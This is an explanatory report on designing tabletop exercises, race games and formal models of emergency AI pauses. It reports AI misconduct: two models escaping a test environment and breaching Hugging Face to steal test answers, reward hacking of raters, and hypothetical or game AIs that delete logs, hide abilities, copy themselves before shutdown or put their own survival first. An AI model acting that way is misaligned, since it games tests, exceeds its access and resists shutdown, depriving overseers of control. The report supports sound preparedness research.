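# Emergency pauses in simulations of misaligned AI: design, triggers and evidence

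## What an emergency pause is and how a simulation represents it

In an emergency pause, a company or government temporarily stops specified AI activities in response to a sign of danger. Here, the danger is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at a time when people may be losing the ability to direct, correct or stop it. Few people have ever faced the decision to pause, so planners simulate it. They run tabletop exercises in which officials respond to an invented crisis, or they model the race between developers as a set of equations and solve it. Both methods need a definite rule for which computers stop doing what, and the outcome depends heavily on that rule.

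### Training, inference and research

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which developers set through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published that February, divides this work into stages, two of which matter most for a pause. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model on narrower material and reward it for good outputs. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so an order that covers only large pre-training runs leaves out much of what now makes models more capable.

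Inference is running a trained model to do work, such as answering a customer's question or operating an agent (a model with tools that plans and acts on a computer over many steps) inside the developer's own company. Research, the search for better methods, is a separate activity, but it increasingly relies on inference. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. A company in that position could not switch off its internal models without also slowing its research.

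A pause that stops only one activity leaves the others running. When a developer stops a training run, the run produces no stronger model, but the existing model keeps working. When the developer stops inference, the existing model can do nothing more on the developer's machines, but its weights are still on disk and anyone with access can start it again. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The models were taking that test at the time, which is inference, so an order that stopped only training would not have stopped them.

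Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the distinction into an equation. A developer divides its computing power among inference, capability research (which includes training stronger models) and safety research. The chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, Ḟ the speed at which capability is rising, and S the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The term k(F) · Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause sets Ḟ to zero and removes the training term at once. The danger from the existing model remains, and it shrinks only as safety knowledge grows.

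Whether "stop research" includes safety research matters a great deal. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they illustrate the difference. A year of safety work at the usual 5% of computing power cuts the monthly danger at a given capability to about 36% of its original level. Half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power, so if the order also shut the safety teams out of the data centre, the danger would fall only to about 60%. Quadrupling the safety teams' share of computing power would bring it down to about 21%.

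The equation omits the share of computing power that goes to inference, so λ would not change if a developer in Gan's model switched off every running copy of a suspect AI system. The equation therefore does not distinguish a pause in training from one that also turns the system off. A simple fix is to let h depend on whether and where the system is running.

### Misalignment and loss of control

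A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this happens. Sometimes the training reward imperfectly reflects what the developer wanted. In one experiment, AI systems trained on people's ratings of their answers got better at persuading the raters that an answer was right, but did not get more answers right. In other cases, the model learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

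Nobody watching the coin agent in training could have seen its fault, because it behaved correctly. Testing is only a limited help, since models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. A simulation therefore usually has to treat misalignment as a probability, at least for the people deciding whether to pause.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole response framework on whether control can still be regained, and a simulation of a pause needs to make the same distinction. A pause can give people time to regain control if that is still possible. If it isn't, the pause comes too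 late for the system that escaped, although it may still prevent a more capable one.

Misalignment alone does not produce either outcome. The system also needs the capability to undermine control, and people must have deployed it with enough access to do harm. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is. In February 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. In October, the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still rated loss-of-control scenarios as weakly plausible, while supporting continued monitoring of the capabilities that could lead to them. The breach is consistent with both assessments. Two models did something nobody intended, across company lines, but the episode falls well short of the strict definition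 because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own.

### Pause, slowdown, halt and shutdown

People use these terms loosely, and a participant who hears "shut it down" may picture anything from turning off one server to halting the whole industry. The definitions below distinguish the terms.

| Term | What it does | What can go on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | Stops specified activities for a time, after a sign of danger | Anything the order does not name |
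| Slowdown | Reduces the pace of development on purpose | Development, at the lower pace |
| Halt | Stops dangerous development for a long or open-ended period, usually by international agreement | Use of existing systems, if the agreement allows it |
| Shutdown | Turns off a system that is already running | Training and research on other systems |

By September 2026, Fortune (2026) had reported training pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. After the breach, OpenAI also shut down the unreleased prototype involved by deactivating it, encrypting it and restricting researchers' access to it. The encryption protects the model's weights, which turning it off would not do. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, makes finer distinctions among the options for a single system. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle,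 suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*.

The best-known proposal for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. Its signers wanted to prohibit AI that far exceeds human ability until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

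### From "pause now" to the ability to pause

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023 that collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signers asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff explained that other research and products already on the market could continue. They suggested using each training run's total computation to decide which had to stop, and argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

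The signers set the start date because they judged that the time had come, not because of a finding about a particular model. When the six months ran out, the institute published its signers' reflections under the title *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A different proposal was already circulating, that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause only if they find them, which means a pause may never happen. *Coordinated Pausing*, which sets out a scheme of this kind, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

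By 2026 the main demand had moved from pausing immediately to building the ability to pause. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces it in full. The employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Company leaders later made more detailed proposals.

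The word "pacing" was chosen deliberately. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. This policy difference is easy to lose in a simulation that offers players only "race" and "stop".

The change in demand, from the pause in the 2023 letter to a standing ability to pause, also adds parts to the simulation. Simulating the letter's pause requires a start date, a threshold and a length. Anthropic's requirements for a standing ability to pause include a trigger, a condition for lifting the pause, someone to adjudicate, and a way for each developer to verify that the others have stopped. A simulation that omits these parts is testing the 2023 proposal.

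### Three kinds of simulation

The shortest format is a single crisis meeting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior US officials, and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. The method predates its use for AI scenarios. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* traces its "The Day After" exercises back to studies of nuclear proliferation.

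A meeting of this kind is a good way to learn what people need to know before they will order a pause, and which powers they find they lack. It cannot show whether the pause would have worked, because the exercise ends with a recommendation and does not simulate the months that follow. Four runs are also too few to estimate how often real officials would choose one course over another.

A game that covers years can play out the months of a pause. In Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and technology companies racing towards radically transformative AI, so a rival can honour a pause, cheat on it or exploit it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Cooperation was hard and usually came from the top down, through governments, and deception was common even under agreements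 to slow down. These findings can help people designing a pause see where it is likely to fail. But they rest on what three lead facilitators recalled in structured interviews, and the game starts from conditions that resemble a race, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a real agreement is to fail.

Long experience with a wargame format does not make its results a forecast. After Russia invaded Ukraine, *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight years of exercises to compare the Russian forces in them with the real ones, which had performed relatively poorly. The designers of those exercises had an existing army to study, whereas the designer of a game about misaligned AI has to invent much of the adversary.

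Formal models replace the players with equations. The analyst specifies what each side wants and what each action does, then works out which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. The assumptions are explicit, so anyone can change one and see how the results change. One of these assumptions is how the model represents a pause, and recent models differ on it.

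Roussel and colleagues give each of two states a choice between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, with maximum safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm picks any speed from zero to one, where zero is a pause and anything in between is a slowdown. Risk depends on how far the most capable model is above a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, so the risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. If the model is ahead by three months of full-speed progress and safety advances at half that speed, the pause has to last six months to close the gap.

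For an emergency, I would not treat these as interchangeable.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a paused state adds no danger of its own. That assumption suits the question of whether to build superintelligence at all, but when a dangerous AI already exists, it leaves out the harm that AI could do during the pause. Fudenberg and Koh, like Gan, treat the existing AI as still dangerous during a pause.

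Game theory identifies stable outcomes but doesn't predict what the other player will do, as Roussel and colleagues point out. In Fudenberg and Koh's results, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not when the risk of disaster is low, and the reverse is true when the risk is high. In the middle range both are stable, so stability alone doesn't determine which will occur. Watching people play can at least suggest what leads them to one or the other.

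### A test case

An invented case makes the design choices easier to compare. Suppose company A has the most capable model. It leads company B by three months and a rival state's project by nine months, meaning they would need that long to reach A's present capability. There is a 10% chance that A's newest model is misaligned. All the numbers are illustrative, and a designer with better ones can replace them.

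If A pauses alone, B catches up after three months. After six months, B is ahead and the state project is three months behind where A stopped. If A and B pause together, they have nine months before the state project catches up.

These calculations work only if "lead" means the time a follower needs to catch a stopped leader. Gan distinguishes this from the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In Gan's scenario, a follower with a calendar lag of six months needs twelve months to catch up, because about 81% of its early progress comes from the spread of the leader's ideas, and that contribution disappears as the gap closes. A designer who entered the calendar lag as the lead would overstate how much A loses by pausing.

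The 10% is the chance that the model has the wrong goals. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on what the model can do and what it has access to. In a crisis meeting, A's staff would present the 10% to the committee as an estimate, and somebody would dispute it. In a longer game, the facilitator could secretly roll a ten-sided die at the start to decide whether the model has the wrong goals, and the players would learn the result only if their tests were good enough or a misaligned model acted on its goals. In a formal model, the 10% is a parameter that the analyst can raise until pausing becomes A's better choice.

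## Simulating a single crisis meeting

A simulated crisis meeting presents company A's problem to people who might one day face it, and needs only a dozen or so players, a facilitator and about two hours. According to Rich Girven of RAND, researchers there had run 52 such meetings across nine AI scenarios by October 2025. He says the goal is to prepare people rather than to predict events. Their account of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, is detailed enough for others to copy the exercise.

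### How the meeting runs

The players in Robot Insurgency played the Principals Committee, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor who had convened them. Smith and colleagues asked for only light role-play. A player representing the Treasury, for instance, would argue for its interests without imitating any actual secretary. The format needs ten to sixteen players, who don't have to prepare, so the team can repeat it with busy people.

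The exercise has two turns. In each, a subject-matter expert briefs the group and answers questions, and the facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and consequences. The situation changes between turns, usually for the worse. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, but players must assume that technology and politics are much as they are now, so they cannot rely on laws or technology that do not exist yet.

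The players also discuss courses of action that the designers write in advance and present as the work of the players' staffs. In a pause exercise, this list needs the most care because "shut it down" can be an order to several different people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives two examples. A developer can revoke or restrict access to the model causing the emergency, and a company that rents out computing power can suspend the hardware a runaway model needs in order to spread. Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing an escaped system from neutralising it. Officials who isolate a data centre have contained whatever is inside, but they have not removed copies elsewhere or stopped anyone from training a successor.

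At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks the players to reassess their recommendations from the first. Some groups also "backcast", working out what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider the debrief essential, because much of a wargame's value lies in how and why people reached a decision. After a pause exercise, the most useful question for each player is what evidence would have changed their mind. Serving officials may not want to admit that they misread a briefing, so the facilitator should promise that nobody will be blamed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends the same for reviews of real emergencies, on the grounds that people then disclose more.

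### Robot Insurgency

The first briefing describes a massive cyberattack on the United States. It has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players reconvene and learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

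In the first turn, the players had to plan for more than one possible attacker. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had done it, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they settled on measures that made sense in either case: hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

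Every group also wanted to turn off machines that the attack might have infected and to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure. But the players doubted that the United States could carry out a shutdown on that scale, and they asked whether it could turn off only the riskiest systems. They had no inventory of what was deployed where and no ready way to coordinate with the manufacturers, some of which were foreign. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a command sent over the network might not work on a compromised machine. Lacking a better list of what to disconnect, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also asked how much their emergency measures would harm society and the economy.

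Once they knew AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many players thought the agents had spread too far for any response to work well. All four groups wanted to cooperate with China and wished a back channel had been set up in advance.

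Smith and colleagues do not report that any group recommended stopping AI training or development. At least some players in every run expected that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they argued for a plan to continue research and development during the attack.

That was a reasonable response to this scenario. Stopping training would not have affected agents already running on other people's machines. It might have prevented a more capable successor, but no developer in the published scenario is training one, so the players had no particular reason to consider that.

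The four runs had very different players. In the fourth run, all eleven players were current or former officials, three of them principals. The third run had no principals, and nine of its twelve players were junior analysts. Across the four runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

The groups also differed in some of what they discussed. Two discussed the public's reaction, and players in both disagreed about whether civilians should help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, or whether vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in networked products. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network, which any coordinated response would depend on. Smith and colleagues do not say which groups these were, so readers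 can't tell from the results whether experienced officials shut things down faster or slower than junior analysts.

### Exercises in Europe and Washington

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Germany, the Netherlands and France each hosted one session, in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. A pause order has to be addressed to someone, and the scenario included FlowGPT's developer, which the players' own government had publicly backed and funded.

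The officials' proposals included restricting access to FlowGPT, which would amount to a partial pause in inference. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure of governance and harming a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance.

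In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. Restricting FlowGPT would no longer keep the criminals from using such a model, and the government had lost its leverage. This twist is worth borrowing because it tests whether officials still favour a pause once a substitute is available. It is also realistic, as *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that people can already download many open-weight models and use them to cause harm, and that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems.

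FlowGPT did what its users, who were criminals, asked, though, so it was not misaligned. Closing their accounts is a plausible remedy for criminal use, but a model with the wrong goals could be dangerous whoever used it. The European exercises are therefore better evidence of how officials treat a developer they depend on than of how they would respond to signs of misalignment.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 that came closer to the setting of an emergency pause. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab. They represented US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. Later updates added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility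 that China had discovered artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at any intellectual task. That last update gives the players a stronger reason not to pause an American lab, even if the evidence against the lab's own system is getting stronger.

The teams debated how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the system. The institute did not report an order to pause or describe what each team decided. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. The scenario is a good model for a pause exercise, but the published results give little evidence of what officials would do.

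### Putting a pause on the menu

Company A's case needs only a few additions to become an exercise in which pausing is a real choice. Suppose that agents built on A's newest model have disrupted ambulance dispatch in two cities, and people have died. A's staff put the chance that the model is misaligned at 10% and think it more likely that a criminal is controlling the agents through a stolen account. Meanwhile, A is training a successor. The staff's menu could look like this:

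| Order | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor more closely | Nothing | Everything |
| Cut off A's customers | Agents that customers run on A's servers | A's internal copies and all training |
| Stop the successor's training run | Work on that stronger model | The suspect model |
| Shut down the suspect model | Every copy on machines that A controls | Copies elsewhere, and training of other models |
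| Pause training at A and B | Work on stronger models at both companies | The suspect model and the rival state's project |

Players can combine these orders and probably should here, since no single order both protects the two cities and keeps A from finishing a more capable model with the same fault. The briefer should also describe the downsides of each option, including how much of its lead A would lose.

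Robot Insurgency's second briefing removes all doubt about the cause. A pause exercise should leave some, because in a real emergency officials would probably have to decide before anyone was sure. For example, A's engineers could discover between turns that the agents had been deleting their own activity logs. Suppose the probability of misalignment was 10% before this discovery (odds of 1:9), and the designer decides that a misaligned model would be six times as likely to delete its logs as a model with the right goals. The probability then rises to 40% (odds of 6:9). Doing this calculation beforehand keeps the briefer from announcing a bigger increase than the evidence justifies.

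The opening briefing must also give the players something they can still stop. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) grades loss of control by severity. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few containment options remain. Robot Insurgency is close to that level by its second turn. A's case starts well below level 5, with the suspect model still mostly on machines that A controls.

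Two hours is enough for a fifteen-minute briefing and a thirty-minute discussion in each turn, followed by a half-hour debriefing. At the end of each turn, each player should write down a recommendation before the group agrees on one. Otherwise, the notetaker may record only the most senior person's opinion.

### What distorts the result

The wording of the options can give players a hint about the cause of the crisis. Robot Insurgency's published summary of the first turn has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents", although the players do not learn until the second turn that AI agents are responsible. If the players' own briefing used similar words, it gave them a strong hint. People invited to a "Day After AGI" exercise will suspect an AI anyway. RAND's team also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen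 the discussion. That is sensible when the aim is to collect ideas, as it was here, but differences between runs may come from these changes rather than from the players.

A simple check is to have players write down what they would do before they see any options, and again afterwards. If nobody mentions a pause the first time and most choose one the second time, the list of options probably suggested the idea. The designer can also change the order of the options from run to run and describe the drawbacks of each in equal detail.

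Players may also lean towards action, because they have come to recommend a response to a disaster and waiting can feel like failing. Nor does anyone in the room have to live with the consequences of a shutdown. In Robot Insurgency, players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. That could be good judgment, since waiting may be more dangerous. To tell whether players are weighing the evidence or just favouring action, the designer can write a second version of A's case in which the cause is a criminal with a stolen account, and give some groups clues that point that way. If those groups order a pause just as often as the others, they are responding more to the drama of the meeting than to the evidence.

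A single crisis meeting may be the wrong test for gradual loss of control, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think is the most likely kind. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, its staff call for systematic monitoring rather than rushed intervention in mid-crisis, and they regard losing control too slowly for anyone to notice as the most dangerous scenario. In a two-hour exercise, the facilitator tells everyone at the start that something is wrong, so the exercise cannot measure whether officials would have noticed the problem themselves.

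Nobody played the developer in Robot Insurgency, although its players remarked that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies and that the government might need to work with them. Without a developer in the game, a pause order takes effect as soon as the group agrees on it. Someone playing the developer could refuse, ask for a week's delay, offer to cut off customers but keep the training run going, or dispute the 10%. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour US government exercise in June 2024 that included officials from those three companies. Companies also rehearse on their own. OpenAI told Curi that it runs preparedness exercises, and Curi reports that executives at several AI companies are privately planning for the political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. If government officials and companies only practise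 separately, neither will learn how the other reacts to a pause order.

The AI also needs a player. Robot Insurgency's players wanted to understand the agents' motives, but the agents were part of the scenario and could not respond to the group's decisions. A real misaligned system might copy itself elsewhere when it detected an impending shutdown, or behave perfectly until the pause ended. A facilitator can play the AI, with a secret goal and a short list of permitted moves.

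A language model could play the AI too, but replacing the officials with language models is more questionable. Panda and Reddie object that such games yield data about language models rather than people, though a designer could run thousands of meetings overnight. They discuss an experiment in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three frontier models play out nuclear crises against one another. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Panda and Reddie suspect that this partly reflects the models' training material, since published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. They think the models are better used to draft scenarios, prepare answers to players' likely questions and sort through the notes afterwards.

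Simulations with human players are run only a few times. If all four Robot Insurgency groups had ordered a pause, that would still be weak evidence that most groups would, because four pauses in a row would happen about one time in twenty even if only 47% of comparable groups would pause (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Ten unanimous runs would be stronger evidence, since the pause rate would have to be 74% for that result to be equally likely. RAND has run a single scenario, about an AI-generated virus, ten times with 119 participants, as described in *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

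Comparing two versions of an exercise takes even more runs, because chance can produce large differences between a few groups. For example, three of four groups might pause with one menu and one of four with another. If the menu had no effect and four of the eight groups were going to pause anyway, a gap at least that large would occur about half the time. Counting players instead of groups doesn't solve the problem, because people in the same room influence one another.

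These calculations also assume that the groups are a random sample of the actual decision-makers. RAND chose its players partly for their involvement in AI policy and partly on the recommendation of its own experts and other invitees, so they had probably thought about AI more than a typical Cabinet has. To estimate how often officials would pause, a designer needs to recruit people who hold the relevant posts, whatever their interest in AI, and give every group the same scenario and menu. RAND has the capacity for this, since its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of simulations. For later runs of Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues suggest letting players identify the attacker quickly. If they changed nothing else, they could see whether knowing the cause sooner alters what officials are willing to shut down.

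## Simulating a race that lasts several years

The players have to keep playing through the months after the crisis meeting to learn what company A would lose and gain by pausing, while company B and the rival state's project decide how to respond. In a race game, each turn stands for a few months or more, and players must weigh a pause against every other use of the turn, such as training a stronger model, stealing a rival's or negotiating. In a payoff model, the designer sets in advance what each side gains from racing or pausing, whereas players in a game can want things the designer never thought of. But someone still has to rule on what the players' moves achieve, and those rulings can determine who wins.

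### Turns and the capability track

The simplest way to keep score is a track of numbered spaces, where each space is the progress that researchers would make in a month without help from AI. Suppose A pauses on space 20, with B on 14 and the state project on 11. B's own AI doubles the pace of its research, so B moves two spaces a month and catches up with A in three months. The state project has no such help, so it moves one space a month and needs nine months. These leads are the same as in the test case, but they now depend on speeds that can change during play. If B finishes a better model six weeks into A's pause and starts moving three spaces a month, it catches up in two and a half months.

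*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, measures speed in much the same way. Its "progress multiplier" compares the pace of research with and without AI's help. At a multiplier of 1.5, researchers using AI do in a week what would otherwise take them a week and a half. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the scenario counts as about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power.

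By the time the scenario's leading company has to decide whether to slow down, its best AI can speed up research about 70-fold. Pausing for a month at that point means losing almost six years of algorithmic progress at the unaided pace, unless diminishing returns set in first, which the authors expect to happen eventually. If turns still last three months at this stage, a paused company has no chance to react before a rival passes it, so turns should get shorter as research speeds up.

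The length of the session also limits how much simulated time it can cover. Omega Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the notice for a session in Montreal, describes turns of about half an hour, each covering one to three months. A session of three to four hours has room for six to eight such turns, or between six months and two years of simulated time. A designer can cover more by using longer turns at the start, when little is happening, or by bringing the players back for a second session.

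### Secret moves and safety rolls

Players need to be able to break a promise without everyone knowing. Each team can write two orders a turn, one that the facilitator reads aloud and one that the team carries out. B can then announce that it has joined A's pause but keep training.

Intelligence Rising has secret moves of this kind. According to its page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. It now has five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play game and an educational board game. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe, and earlier safety work improves the odds. If the teams have made an agreement, a defection check determines whether anyone is breaking it.

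In 43 games played over four years, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw races destabilise the simulated world and concluded that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. No team delayed deploying a system for safety reasons.

That last finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes a company would pause voluntarily. If 7% of comparable games included such a delay, the chance of seeing none in 43 games would be about 4%. But this calculation assumes that the games were alike and that the facilitators remembered every case. Some games may also have ended before anyone had a system to deploy.

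The safety roll may also be partly responsible. If it happens only at deployment, a team knows its general odds but has no evidence about the particular system it is releasing. A's engineers, by contrast, have found deleted activity logs. Designers who want to test an emergency pause should let warning signs, including some false ones, appear before the roll. Otherwise the game instead tests whether players will give up speed for better odds.

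### Drawing the AI's goals

In the AI Futures Project's own exercise, a player plays the AI. The group's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, which it had run more than 30 times. The game opens in April 2027 of the scenario, when a US company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The designers start there because they consider it the last point at which their scenario feels close to a robust prediction, and they doubt that governments would intervene heavily before then. Cyberattacks occur in every game. Most games end with somebody building superintelligence, and a few have ended in world war.

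This starting point makes a pause difficult, because if the US company stops alone, China still has the same model and can keep improving it. A designer who wants to test whether an earlier pause would have worked needs to start the simulation earlier.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which his character became more capable, including at training its own successors. He rolled dice at the start to set its values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. Such an AI might cooperate for most of the game and become dangerous only when somebody proposes to shut it down, so it is a good character for testing a pause. Adler also pointed out that a human player probably plans less well than a superintelligence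 would.

Other players' stories suggest that there should be more than two kinds of AI goals. In one game, every AI was misaligned, but they still refused to build superintelligence because they did not think they could control it. In another, the Western AI meant well but kept hiding its abilities. Its developers did not know its goals, so they were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had wanted a smooth transition. If players remember these games correctly, the AIs in both slowed development without humans ordering them to.

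Choosing the AI's goals at random in every game is realistic, but it wastes runs. If the chance of misalignment is 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of ten games will include a misaligned AI. The designer can instead make the AI misaligned in five of the ten, tell every group that the chance is 10%, and explain the arrangement in the debrief. The designer then has to weight the results. If the humans lose four of the five games with a misaligned AI and none of the others, the raw loss rate is 40%, but the estimate for A's actual situation is 0.1 × 80%, or 8%.

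### Deciding what a pause achieves

Suppose A stops for three months while its safety team tests the suspect model. Nobody knows how likely the team would be to detect misalignment if it were present, so the facilitator has to choose a probability.

With a 50% monthly detection rate, three months of testing would expose a misaligned model 87.5% of the time. A clean result would cut the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1.4%, assuming no false positives. With a 10% monthly rate, the tests would expose a misaligned model only 27% of the time, and a clean result would leave the chance of misalignment at 7.5%. In both cases A has lost its whole lead over B. Although all the players made the same decision to pause, those given the higher detection rate will probably conclude that it was worthwhile, and those given the lower one may decide that it was a waste.

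The facilitator should therefore write down these numbers, and the reasons for them, before play begins. In the Montreal session, the facilitator is called "Reality", plays every role without a player, and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. The facilitator also decides which outcomes count as uncertain. A facilitator who thinks staff would obviously obey a pause order will not roll for it, so the players will never see a pause fail because the staff kept working.

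Some rulings concern what has to exist before a move is possible. When the AI Futures team drafted a later scenario, they wanted the US and China to agree to a pause at an early stage. They then realised that the agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. In a game, a facilitator who lets players announce a verified pause without asking how they would verify it is assuming that this technology already exists.

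### Two games with opposite winners

A participant in two of the AI Futures exercises reported that humans easily won one and the AIs easily won the other.

In the American game, the US executive was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to stop AI development for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and the humans won. The agreement resembled the project's later policy plan, which called for a "verified slowdown" by the US and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

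In the Chinese game, China's leaders had the same qualities and considered both human extinction and American domination unacceptable. Everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in real life, and China failed to get the pause it wanted.

The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks fail, the US can carry on, probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so China has reason to take almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposed the deal, it had little to offer the US, which was ahead and unconcerned. China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose the US. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively. But it had little time, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence.

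The Chinese game also showed how tests can miss a misaligned AI. The AI in that game sought power but observed some ethical limits, and the American labs tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway. A US promise to pause after a failed test would therefore not have led to a pause.

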